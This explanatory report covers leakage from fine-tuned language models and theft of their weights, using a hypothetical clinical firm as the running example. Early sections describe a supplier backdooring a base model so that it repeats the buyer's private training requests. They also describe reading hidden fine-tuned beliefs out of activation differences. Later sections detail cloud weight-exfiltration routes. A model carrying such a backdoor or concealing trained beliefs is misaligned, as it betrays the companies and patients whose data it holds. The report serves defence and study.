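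This matters to the clinical firm because a patient with ten visits may have the same phone number in ten notes. Removing duplicate documents, a common precaution, would leave the repeated number in place, since every note is different. The firm would have to remove the numbers themselves. Removing names and other details is an imperfect protection, because attackers can reconstruct some of them from the surrounding text, as Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) note in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*.

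An attacker who knows none of the surrounding text usually gets much less, unless the attacker supplied the base model. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of attack. Before releasing a model, a dishonest supplier trains it to obey a hidden instruction to repeat a training request that begins with a given word. A company then fine-tunes the model on private data. When the supplier later sends the instruction through the company's API, the model produces the company's training requests instead of the supplier's.

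Zhang and colleagues tried this on four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion weights, and two sets of 5,000 private examples. In the best realistic case, they recovered 76.3% of the requests word for word. When they knew the requests' opening words, the figure rose to 94.9%. On one dataset, a simple version of the backdoor raised the share of requests recovered from Qwen2.5-7B from 9.1% to 39.6%.

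The attack relies on the model being trained to predict the requests as well as the answers, which several popular training programs do by default. For the clinical firm, the requests are the patients' notes and the answers are the clinicians' summaries, so the default would put the more sensitive part of the data at risk. Training only on the answers removes the basis of the attack. Training for longer does not remove the backdoor, and more passes through the data can even improve the extraction.

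The attack also takes so many requests that a host watching its traffic could notice it. Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers for each opening word, so trying 50 words takes 100,000 requests. A thief could run the same requests on a stolen copy without anyone seeing them.

### What the weights add

Someone with the weights can also look inside the model while it runs. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of numbers, called activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and their originals on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences. They translated the average into words with a standard tool. They also amplified it and added it to the fine-tuned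 model's activations while that model answered ordinary questions.

The differences reflected the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they yielded words such as "culinary", and when the difference was amplified, the model answered unrelated questions with text resembling a baking manual. Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which could also ask the models five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

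The trace is strongest when all the training examples have something in common, as patient notes do. Mixing in ordinary web text removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well. Broad training, of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot, left little or no trace.

Mixing in other data is less effective against a newer method. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared only the scores that the two models give to each next token. At every position in a set of random texts, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counted which tokens appeared most often across the lists. This worked better than comparing activations, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. They also tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, which other researchers had trained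 to hold 52 odd beliefs and then to hide them. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of these beliefs, including "chocolate" for the belief that AI graders prefer recipes with chocolate.

An outsider may be able to guess the general subject without any of this. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters on 18 datasets in five fields, such as medicine and computer code. A simple classifier then predicted the field of adapters whose datasets it had never seen. It was right 64% of the time using the model's answers to neutral questions, 61% using activations and 42% using statistics about the weights, compared with 20% for guessing. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model and collect its answers. The result for weights is shaky because a cautious estimate of the margin of error includes 20%. Rane's statistics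 also discard much of the information in the weights, so the experiment does not show that weights reveal less than answers do.

With both the base and fine-tuned weights, a thief can also assemble a substitute for the training data. Morris and colleagues calculated how training on each passage in a large collection of public text would change the base model, then picked passages whose combined effect would move it towards the fine-tuned weights. In one test, the fine-tuned model sorted news stories into four categories. A new model trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, chosen this way and labelled by the fine-tuned model, sorted 80% of stories correctly, compared with 66% for passages chosen at random and 88% for the real training data. A thief could use such a substitute to train a different base model, whose weights would not match the stolen ones. *WARP* (2026) proposes a related method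 for estimating how much of the training data came from each field, which a competitor could use to infer where a company had focused its effort.

Further training can also bring back information that a model seems to have forgotten. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied six models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses from the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. After more training on Wikipedia text, the models gave the right address less often. Li and colleagues then had each model generate addresses, kept those to which it assigned the highest probability, and trained a new adapter on them. This raised the share of correct addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points, although the researchers supplied no real addresses.

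In one comparison, the adapters raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses but did not raise it in a matching model that had not. The method worked much less well when names and addresses followed no pattern, or when the model had been trained specifically to remove the information. Still, a company that fine-tunes a model on private data and then trains it on something else should not assume the private data are gone.

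### Why studies of membership inference disagree

Many studies have found that membership inference barely works on large base models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation that these models are trained on enormous datasets for only a few passes, so each text has only a slight effect on the weights. Some apparent successes came from flawed tests. If the training texts are all from before 2023 and the texts the model wasn't trained on are all from after it, an attack can score well by recognising dates. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) deals with this by matching the two groups on period, quality and vocabulary, and it includes a deliberately mismatched version to show how much the flaw affects results.

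Success also depends on the strength of the attack. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that attacks using little compute often do no better than guessing, while those that use more compute to train several extra models for comparison clearly beat guessing, even on base models.

A weak attack can make a fine-tuned model look safer than it is. Marek and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Pythia 1B, an open research model, on a set of chat conversations, then tested how well attacks could identify the training texts. They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. An attack that used the base model for comparison reached only 0.51, which suggested that the adapter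 was safe. When the researchers instead used a second model, fine-tuned on different conversations from the same collection, the AUC rose to 0.86. An attacker therefore does better with data similar to the firm's, which a rival in the same business may well have.

Adapters tend to leak less than full fine-tuning. On the same conversations, full fine-tuning scored 0.94 and 1.00 in the two attacks. *SOFT* (2025) also found LoRA more private on a larger Pythia model when both were trained to the same performance, although some attacks still worked. A higher rank gives an adapter more capacity to memorise. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that memorisation rose with rank and then levelled off, so a company also gains some privacy by choosing the lowest rank that performs well enough.

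A moderately successful attack may reveal little about any one person. With rank-32 adapters, the method in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified 4.8% of training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of others. At those rates, if an attacker tested letters about 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, the attack would flag 48 of those 1,000 and 990 of the others. About 95% of the people it flagged would not be in the data.

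Membership scores are also poor at predicting extraction. Noor and colleagues checked whether the secrets with the highest scores were the ones their models revealed. The best scoring method had an AUC of only 0.69, and the window-based method had 0.54. A company that wants to know whether its model will reveal phone numbers therefore has to try to extract some.

### Differentially private training

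Differential privacy is the only widely used defence with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. For any set of possible results,

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger privacy guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, a result can be at most about 1.1 times as likely with the example as without it at ε = 0.1, about 148 times at ε = 5, and nearly 3,000 times at ε = 8.

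The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how training updates the weights. At each step, it computes a separate adjustment for each example and shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, which is called clipping. It then adds random noise to the total before changing the weights, which makes it hard to tell from the result whether a particular example contributed.

In Noor and colleagues' experiment, after training with ε = 5, the attacker recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times. Clipping without noise was unreliable. It cut LLaMA's extraction rate from 64% to almost zero for secrets that appeared ten times, but the attacker still recovered every secret that appeared 50 times.

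These results show more protection than differential privacy guarantees. The guarantee applies to a single training example, and it is weaker for a person who appears in several. For a patient with ten notes, ε = 5 for each note becomes ε = 50 for the patient, which guarantees practically nothing. Stronger attacks might therefore succeed where these failed. Marek and colleagues' best membership attack still had an average AUC of 0.64 to 0.71 against LoRA models trained at ε = 8, depending on the kind of data. The attack worked better when the private data resembled the base model's training data.

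Private training can make a model much less accurate. In one of Noor and colleagues' tests, models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. Private training cut Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 87% to 74% and LLaMA's from 79% to 47%, not far above the 33% that guessing would give. But Noor and colleagues used the same settings for private and ordinary training, with batches of 64 examples. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), private training needs very large batches to produce a useful model, so a company that tuned the settings would probably lose less accuracy. It would also pay for more computing. Each private model in that paper took about 24 hours on one GPU.

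The size of the loss also depends on which models are compared. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested Qwen-3-0.6B on clinical knowledge, where it scored 57.4% before fine-tuning on medical text and 26.8% after. Most of the drop came from the fine-tuning itself, and private training added to it. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), privately trained models predicted general English better than an ordinary fine-tune did, because the ordinary one had overfitted to its clinical data. That test used only 50 sentences, none of them clinical, so it does not show that private training would produce better summaries.

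Segal and colleagues propose a cheaper defence that works while the model is answering. At each step, it keeps the fine-tuned model's scores for only a few candidate tokens, such as 20 out of 32,000, and resets the rest to match the base model. It then combines two fine-tuned models so that a token scores high only if both score it highly, which helps to hide a secret that only one of them has learned. They found strong protection against extraction and no visible loss of quality. This could suit a firm worried about its API customers extracting training data. A thief with the weights can skip the step, whereas the effect of differentially private training stays in the weights.

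## How do weights get out of a cloud?

A thief needs a copy of the weights to run these attacks on them directly. Copies of a hosted model usually exist in storage, in the memory of each machine that serves it, and in backups and training checkpoints. Most public knowledge about how outsiders reach these copies comes from security researchers, who break into a service, report the weakness and publish an account once the company has fixed it. Companies have confirmed few thefts of weights, though some may go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place.

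### Open storage and stolen credentials

A thief needs no skill to take weights from open storage. Cloud storage services let an owner create a link that works for anyone who has it, and the link can easily cover more than the owner intended. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), an overview of research by the cloud security company Wiz, lists a case in which AI researchers at Microsoft exposed 38 TB of data. The researchers meant to share some open-source AI material, but their link gave access to the whole storage account. Wiz found the exposure, and no theft came to light. Withdrawing the link ended the exposure. A link that covered one folder and soon expired would have exposed much less data, and for less time.

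Anyone with the right credential (a password, key or token used to prove identity) can open closed storage. A thief who has one can download the weights with a request that looks normal, and encryption at rest does not stop it. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, had an incident of this kind in mid-2024. TechTarget reports that the company detected suspicious activity in Spaces, its service for running AI apps, and had to reset keys and tokens. A reset makes stolen credentials useless, but it can't undo earlier downloads. Criminals also took credentials from Fireworks in October 2026, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

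### Service accounts with too many permissions

Programs in a cloud also have accounts, called service accounts. If a service account can open more than its program needs, anyone who takes over the program can open everything the account can. *ModeLeak*, published in 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this weakness in Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models.

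The researchers deployed a doctored model in a test project they had set up. Code hidden in the model ran under a service account that could read the storage of every other model deployed in the project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google had disabled the export button for such models, so customers could not download their own adapters, but the service account could copy them. In a second test, permission to start a training job was enough to gain access to all of the project's storage and databases.

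Both attacks stayed within one customer's project. The researchers were worried that an employee might download a model from a public site and deploy it next to the company's private ones. Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 advises companies to separate test projects from live ones and let very few people deploy models. In a 2026 follow-up, Unit 42 showed that an AI agent on Vertex AI could misuse broad default permissions in a similar way. In response, Google documented more clearly which accounts the service uses, but this helps only customers who read the documentation and change their settings.

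### Failed separation between customers

Specialist hosts run models for thousands of customers on shared machines and rely on software to keep the customers apart. That's difficult when customers can upload their own models, because some model files, such as those in Python's pickle format, can contain instructions that run as soon as a machine loads the file.

In 2024, Wiz researchers used a file of this kind to test Hugging Face. They uploaded a private model containing hidden instructions and asked the service to run it. This let them obtain credentials and reach other customers' models and datasets because of common configuration errors. The attack was a demonstration, but it is the clearest evidence that one customer of a shared host could get at another's weights. File formats that hold only numbers can't carry hidden instructions. A host that still accepts other formats has to treat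 every uploaded model as a hostile program and isolate it.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a related test at Replicate, another host. Wiz again gained control of the compartment in which its own model ran. The compartment shared a network with a program connected to a central queue that held many customers' requests. Using a second account of its own as the victim, Wiz read a request and its answer and showed that it could change the answer. An attacker could also have sent requests to other customers' private models, but Wiz copied no weight files. Wiz reported the problem in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it promptly. TechTarget reports that Wiz found similar problems in SAP AI Core, a service from the software company SAP. Because three hosts were affected, the cause is more likely to be a common way of building these services than one company's carelessness.

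### Flaws in the software

The program that serves a model has to read its weights, so a flaw in that program can expose them no matter how well the customer has secured the storage. Ben-Sasson and Riancho list products in which Wiz has found flaws, including Triton, which is NVIDIA's program for serving models, and a toolkit that gives isolated programs access to GPUs. The usual fix is an update, which a managed host installs for all its customers but a company that rents machines has to install itself.

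The tools for uploading models can also have flaws. Unit 42 found one in Google's Python toolkit for Vertex AI. If a customer didn't say where to store a model, the toolkit worked out a bucket name from the customer's project ID and region, without checking who owned that bucket. An outsider who had already registered the name would receive the model and could replace it with a doctored version before the customer deployed it. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), the attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. Unit 42 saw no sign that criminals had used the flaw. Google fixed it in version 1.148.0, but companies that still run an older version remain exposed.

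### Insiders and partners

The best-documented real leak of a private model came from a customer rather than a break-in. In early 2024 a strong language model called "Miqu" appeared online, and people suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. VentureBeat reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was quantised, meaning that someone had rounded the weights to make it smaller. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help to trace a copy but did not prevent the leak. Mistral could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A company that lets partners use its model only through an API avoids this risk because it never gives them the weights.

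Unauthorised people can still get API access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, although it had restricted the model to selected organisations. The report concerned use of the model, not copying of its weights. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at the 40 companies in the programme probably had access, and that a leak was bound to happen.

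Employees may have even better access than partners. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, took documents about chips and software, but an engineer with access to such documents may well also have access to a storage bucket that holds weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

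### How long does copying take?

The largest models are harder to copy than an adapter because of their size. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, or 125 MB per second, takes about 4.4 hours. Over the same connection, the clinical firm's whole merged model takes about two minutes and its adapter about a quarter of a second.

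Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of weights. A machine that serves a language model mostly sends out text, which is tiny compared with the weights. If it sends 100 answers a second, each with 500 tokens of about four bytes, its outgoing traffic is 200 KB per second. The owner can cap the connection slightly above that rate without affecting customers, and a thief would then have to send the weights out under the same cap.

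| File | At 1 gigabit per second | At 200 KB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB model | 4.4 hours | 116 days |
| 16 GB merged model | 2 minutes | 22 hours |
| 34 MB adapter | 0.3 seconds | Under 3 minutes |

These times assume the thief uses the entire allowance, which would block answers to customers and reveal the theft. With a tenth of the allowance, the 2 TB model would take over three years, the merged model about nine days, and the adapter less than half an hour.

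Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. They work only if they cover every route out of the cloud, including the channels that staff use to move a new model to another data centre. A thief can also shrink the file first. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, a form of quantisation, would cut the transfer time from 116 days to 29. The defenders of a very large model would still have weeks to notice the theft.

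Restricting who can open a small file, such as an adapter, protects it much more than limiting how fast data can leave. An alarm that goes off when an account downloads more than 1 GB in a day would catch a thief taking the merged model but miss one taking 29 copies of the adapter. An alarm set at 30 MB would go off all day, since ordinary documents and images can be that large. A customer of a shared host may not be able to set any limit, because all customers' traffic leaves through the host's connections.

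### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
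| SL5 | Operations to which such states give top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the report, lists 38 distinct attack routes. Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs, and its chief executive helped write the report. The report estimates how feasible each route is for different kinds of attacker. A company can use these estimates to look for its weakest route, which may be as ordinary as a shared password.

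AI developers mainly use the levels for their most capable models. According to the commentator ailabwatch, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. It recommends the highest of these levels for models that could carry out AI research almost without people. The commentator objects that these are only recommendations and that nobody outside the company can hold it to them. Anthropic has its own standard, ASL-3, which it says protects its weights against most attackers.

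Outsiders doubt that any developer has reached SL5, the top of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai) puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, and *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) says current best practice falls short of SL5. Companies don't publish enough about their defences for anyone else to check these estimates.

Few states would make stealing a clinical summariser their top priority, so SL5 would be an excessive goal for the clinical firm. SL3 is a more sensible goal because criminals and departing employees are realistic threats. But the firm's adapter is only as secure as the host it runs on, and an attacker who breaks into the host to steal a more valuable model may take the adapter too.

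RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, which are even easier to take. A person could pass some of them on in a short conversation or pick them up from a screen. The report identifies 44 attack routes for these insights. An adapter is similarly easy to take, but it is at least a single file that its owner can lock up.

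### Hiding weights in graphics memory

Securing the stored file does not protect the copy in use. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) consider an attacker who reads a GPU's memory from outside the software that serves the model. Earlier researchers had demonstrated one attack that used spare capacity on the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer, and another that used a physical device to record the weights as they crossed that connection.

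The attacker gets unlabelled bytes, but standard serving software stores a model's layers in large, unbroken blocks and in a predictable order, so the attacker can work out which bytes belong where. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2 MB pieces. The serving software keeps a map of where the pieces are, which the attacker doesn't have. CloakLM also fills the connection with meaningless traffic, which leaves less room for copying data out.

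Jain and colleagues tested the defence with Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a Llama model from a copy of the memory in about eight hours, but with the defence on, they failed on as little as 64 MB in the same time. The extra traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

The evidence on the recording device is weaker. Jain and colleagues lacked the hardware, so they simulated the attack in software and tried it on a small yes-or-no image classifier. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, the same as guessing.

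The defence adds little delay. It added about 9 seconds to the loading of the 8-billion-weight model and 36 seconds to that of the largest one, plus around 1.5 seconds per GPU to scatter the pieces. The researchers measured no delay in the answers. Operators can scatter the pieces again while the model runs, to hinder someone who watches for a long time, but the service slows down if they do this very often.

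CloakLM assumes that the operating system and drivers on the serving machine are trustworthy. An intruder who controls them can read the map, and so can a host that runs the software itself. None of the leaks and demonstrations at Google, Hugging Face or Mistral involved reading GPU memory, so CloakLM would not have prevented them. It also does little for adapters. A 34 MB adapter fills only 17 pieces, and Jain and colleagues showed protection only for 64 MB and above. An attacker could copy the adapter out in about a third of a second, even over the slowed connection. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as making theft harder, and CloakLM would probably do that for a merged model of 16 GB.

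### Imitation through a model's answers

A rival can also get much of a model's value by distillation, without copying the file. The clinical firm's clinicians spent 5,000 hours on their summaries. A competitor with 30,000 notes of its own could send one per second through the API, collect all the model's summaries in a little over eight hours and train its own model on them.

The competitor would have different weights, possibly built on another base model, and its summaries might be somewhat worse. It could look for patients' details only in the model's answers, while a thief could also search the weights. Locking the storage would not stop the competitor. The firm would have to limit requests or notice that an account was working through notes in bulk, which a large hospital might also do. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) pointed to the same difficulty for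 the leading AI companies, which have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

Distillation has become a dispute between governments. On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". These tokens came from the models' answers, not from stolen weight files. According to the agencies, the companies bought access directly, through cloud providers, and through services that hide the customer's identity. The agencies say they also used middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among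 teams of developers.

The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for unusual accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm innocent customers. If a host wrongly suspected a hospital that sends thousands of notes, its doctors would receive worse summaries without being told.

Some of the dates in the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Either the period or the list of models must be wrong, though DeepSeek may still have used the earlier models. The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot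 released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had already cited such short gaps in the country's defence, complaining in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that US officials were ignoring how soon Chinese models followed American ones. Five weeks is too short to build a large model from scratch but long enough to fine-tune one on another model's answers, so the timing is inconclusive.

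China's Ministry of Commerce answered the September advisory the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said that the allegations had no basis in fact or law, that companies everywhere use distillation, and that American developers have distilled Chinese models extensively. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told a press conference the same day that the allegations were false and that China's progress came from self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), published by ABC News.

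The two governments also disagree about whether such distillation would be wrong. The American agencies call it malicious partly because it breaks the developers' terms of use. The Chinese ministry regards some of those terms, such as broad geographic restrictions, as an abuse of market power. The clinical firm could likewise forbid customers from training competing models on its answers, and it could sue a competitor that had accepted those terms. Suing a competitor that had bought the answers from a middleman would be harder.

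## What do inference logs reveal about people and businesses?

Someone who reads a model's inference logs learns about its users, as well as what a competitor could learn about the model's abilities by buying its answers in bulk.

### One request, field by field

Suppose the clinical firm wants to buy a smaller company, Harbour Notes, and one of the firm's lawyers asks its internal assistant about a contract. The assistant runs on a host's machines, and a debugging tool records the trace. The table shows an invented example of the trace's contents.

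| Field | Content | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | "Help the legal team. Never mention Project Heron to other staff." | The firm has a secret project, and its lawyers are involved |
| Retrieved contract | Harbour's agreement with its largest hospital customer | Harbour's prices, and that someone has given the firm confidential papers |
| User's question | "Can the hospital cancel if Harbour Notes gets a new owner?" | The firm may be planning to buy Harbour |
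| Tool output | The hospital pays $1.9 million a year, 38% of Harbour's sales | Harbour depends heavily on one customer |
| Access key | A key to the firm's document store | Possibly everything else in the store |
| Account | A named lawyer | Who is working on the purchase |
| Time | Sunday, 23:40 | The work is probably urgent |
| Token count | 31,000 in, 240 out | The lawyer asked a short question about a long document |

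The lawyer typed 11 words, and the software added everything else. A reader can also work out facts that aren't in the trace. For example, if $1.9 million is 38% of Harbour's sales, its total sales are $5 million.

The access key is the most urgent problem. Keys should never appear in a trace, but a tool that fails may print its settings, including the key, in an error message, which the debugging tool then records. Anyone who copies the key can use it until the firm revokes it, even if the firm deletes the log.

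A host that stores only metadata still has the last three fields. Token counts can reveal more than a document's length. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier research in which the number of tokens in a translation could reveal the language, because some languages typically need more tokens than others.

### A month of records

If 500 employees each send 20 requests per working day, the log grows by 210,000 records in a month with 21 working days. A thief can use a language model to search and summarise the records instead of reading them all.

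A search for "Heron" might find a finance manager asking how to value a company with $5 million in sales, a personnel manager drafting letters to Harbour's staff, and a press officer editing an announcement for the 14th. The lawyer's question showed only that the firm was interested in Harbour, but a rival bidder could learn the likely price and the announcement date from the month of records.

A sudden rise in complaints can reveal a product fault. If one clinic complains that a summary left out an allergy, the cause could be a user's mistake. But if the firm's support chatbit goes from three such complaints a week to 45 in the week after an update, the update is probably at fault. Someone with the log could notice this before the firm does.

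Someone who reads inference logs can infer an employee's illness from several weak clues. Suppose 1 in 100 employees has cancer, and one account asks about the side effects of a chemotherapy drug. The employee might be asking about a parent, but if employees with cancer are 10 times as likely as others to ask this, the probability that this employee has cancer rises from 1% to 9%. If the account then asks about long-term sick pay, and someone with cancer is 5 times as likely to ask that, the probability reaches 34%. If the account also goes unused every third Monday, and this pattern is 20 times as likely for someone with cancer, it reaches 91%. That last clue comes from the times of requests, without any text. The calculation assumes that the clues are independent, which real ones rarely are, but it shows how quickly they add up.

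### What people tell chatbots

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) measured how often participants revealed personal data in their own ChatGPT conversations. They did so in 35% of conversations and 22% of individual turns. The rate was 51% in conversations about health and also above 50% in those about mental health. These figures count any personal data, so they do not show how many conversations would harm someone if leaked.

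People also disclose personal information during routine tasks. *Trust No Bot* (2024) studied conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who pastes in a letter to translate may not think of it as disclosing anything. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) notes that researchers have found details such as email addresses, health conditions and passport numbers in such collections. It adds that even "privacy conscious" participants in one study often disclosed sensitive information indirectly.

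WildChat's users are not typical. They found the chatbot on Hugging Face, so they probably know more about technology than most people, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). They had also seen a notice that their chats might be published, and people who believe a conversation is private may well disclose more than they did.

There is less evidence about disclosure at work. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% increase in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data to AI tools. Part of the increase may reflect wider use of AI, and the figure does not measure the share of requests that contain secrets.

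### Inferring what nobody wrote

A log can also reveal facts that a user never stated. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues tested whether language models could infer personal attributes, such as place, age and income, from comments on the discussion site Reddit. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right on its first guess up to 85% of the time and within its top three guesses up to 95% of the time. In one example, the clue to a commenter's location was a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The researchers estimated that the model made such inferences for about a hundredth of what human investigators would cost.

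Newer experiments test whether models can identify people as well as their attributes. In December 2025 Anthropic published, without names, 1,250 interviews that an AI had conducted with professionals about their work. A month later the researcher Tianshi Li showed that widely available models with web search could link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to particular publications, and so to their authors. In those six interviews, the scientists had described their research in enough detail for a search to find it.

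Simon Lermen and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale by matching accounts that belonged to the same person across two collections of online text. Their models extracted clues to identity, searched for similar accounts, and then compared the best candidates. When the method was set so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct, it found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

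These tests used public posts and interviews. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula reveals much less about its author than a Reddit comment about a commute does. But a log groups a person's requests under one account and records when each was sent, and those times can suggest a time zone and working hours.

### Why removing names often fails

Many companies redact their logs, using software to remove or replace sensitive details before storage. Redaction works best on details with a fixed format. A program can find email addresses by their structure, and card numbers by their length and a check digit. Names are harder to identify, because a program may mistake "Rose" or "Will" for ordinary words and miss them, or may delete "Parkinson" from "Parkinson's disease" and make a medical record less useful.

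In the lawyer's request, good redaction would remove the lawyer's name, the access key and perhaps the name Harbour Notes. It would probably leave the contract's terms and the 38% figure, which could be enough for someone in the industry to recognise the company. It would probably also leave the planned acquisition, because redaction looks for personal details and an acquisition isn't one.

Ordinary facts can together identify a person, even without a name, address or identifying number. Suppose a request reveals that the user is a surgeon at a hospital with 3,000 employees, works nights and has just returned from parental leave. If 1 in 30 employees is a surgeon, 100 people fit. If a fifth of them work nights, 20 remain, and if 1 in 20 of those is just back from leave, one person is left.

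WildChat went through automated procedures to remove names, email addresses and similar details before publication. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, later studies found that sensitive data remained, and the collection had to be cleaned again. When a company redacts a private log, researchers may never check it for remaining sensitive data.

Replacing an identifier with a code protects privacy less than deleting it. WildChat contains hashed internet addresses, which are codes that a fixed formula produces from the original addresses. The older and still common kind of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values. If the formula is public and includes no secret value, a computer that calculates a billion codes per second can try every address in under five seconds. Even a code that nobody can reverse links all of one user's requests.

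Language models can improve redaction too. In work presented in 2025, Staab and colleagues had one model infer attributes from a text and another rewrite the passages that revealed them, then repeated the process. This protected privacy better than commercial redaction tools and kept the text more useful. Users can also help remove personal data. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with an interviewing chatbot, and some could then edit their transcripts with help from an AI. This reduced the personal data without making the interviews less useful to researchers. Both methods require another model to read the original text, so a company that wants to keep that text from a host has to run the model itself.

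### DeepSeek and 302.ai

In January 2025 Wiz looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's public systems and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, going back to 6 January. They included the time, the internal service involved, chat history in plain text and access keys, much like the fields in the lawyer's trace.

The database also accepted commands. Depending on DeepSeek's settings, an attacker might have used them to read passwords and files from the server, but Wiz did not try. According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, Wiz wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. It got no reply, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Wiz thought others had probably seen the data, but it is unclear whether anyone accessed or stole it, according to OECD's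 *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025).

The second exposure involved 302.ai, which gives customers access to models from several makers, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026 researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that one of 302.ai's storage buckets on Microsoft's cloud was open to the public. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files totaling 22.72 TB. More than 144,000 of them were chat logs containing prompts, answers, model names, times and token costs. Some included dates of birth and home addresses. More than 26,000 compressed archives held more conversation data, including users' attachments.

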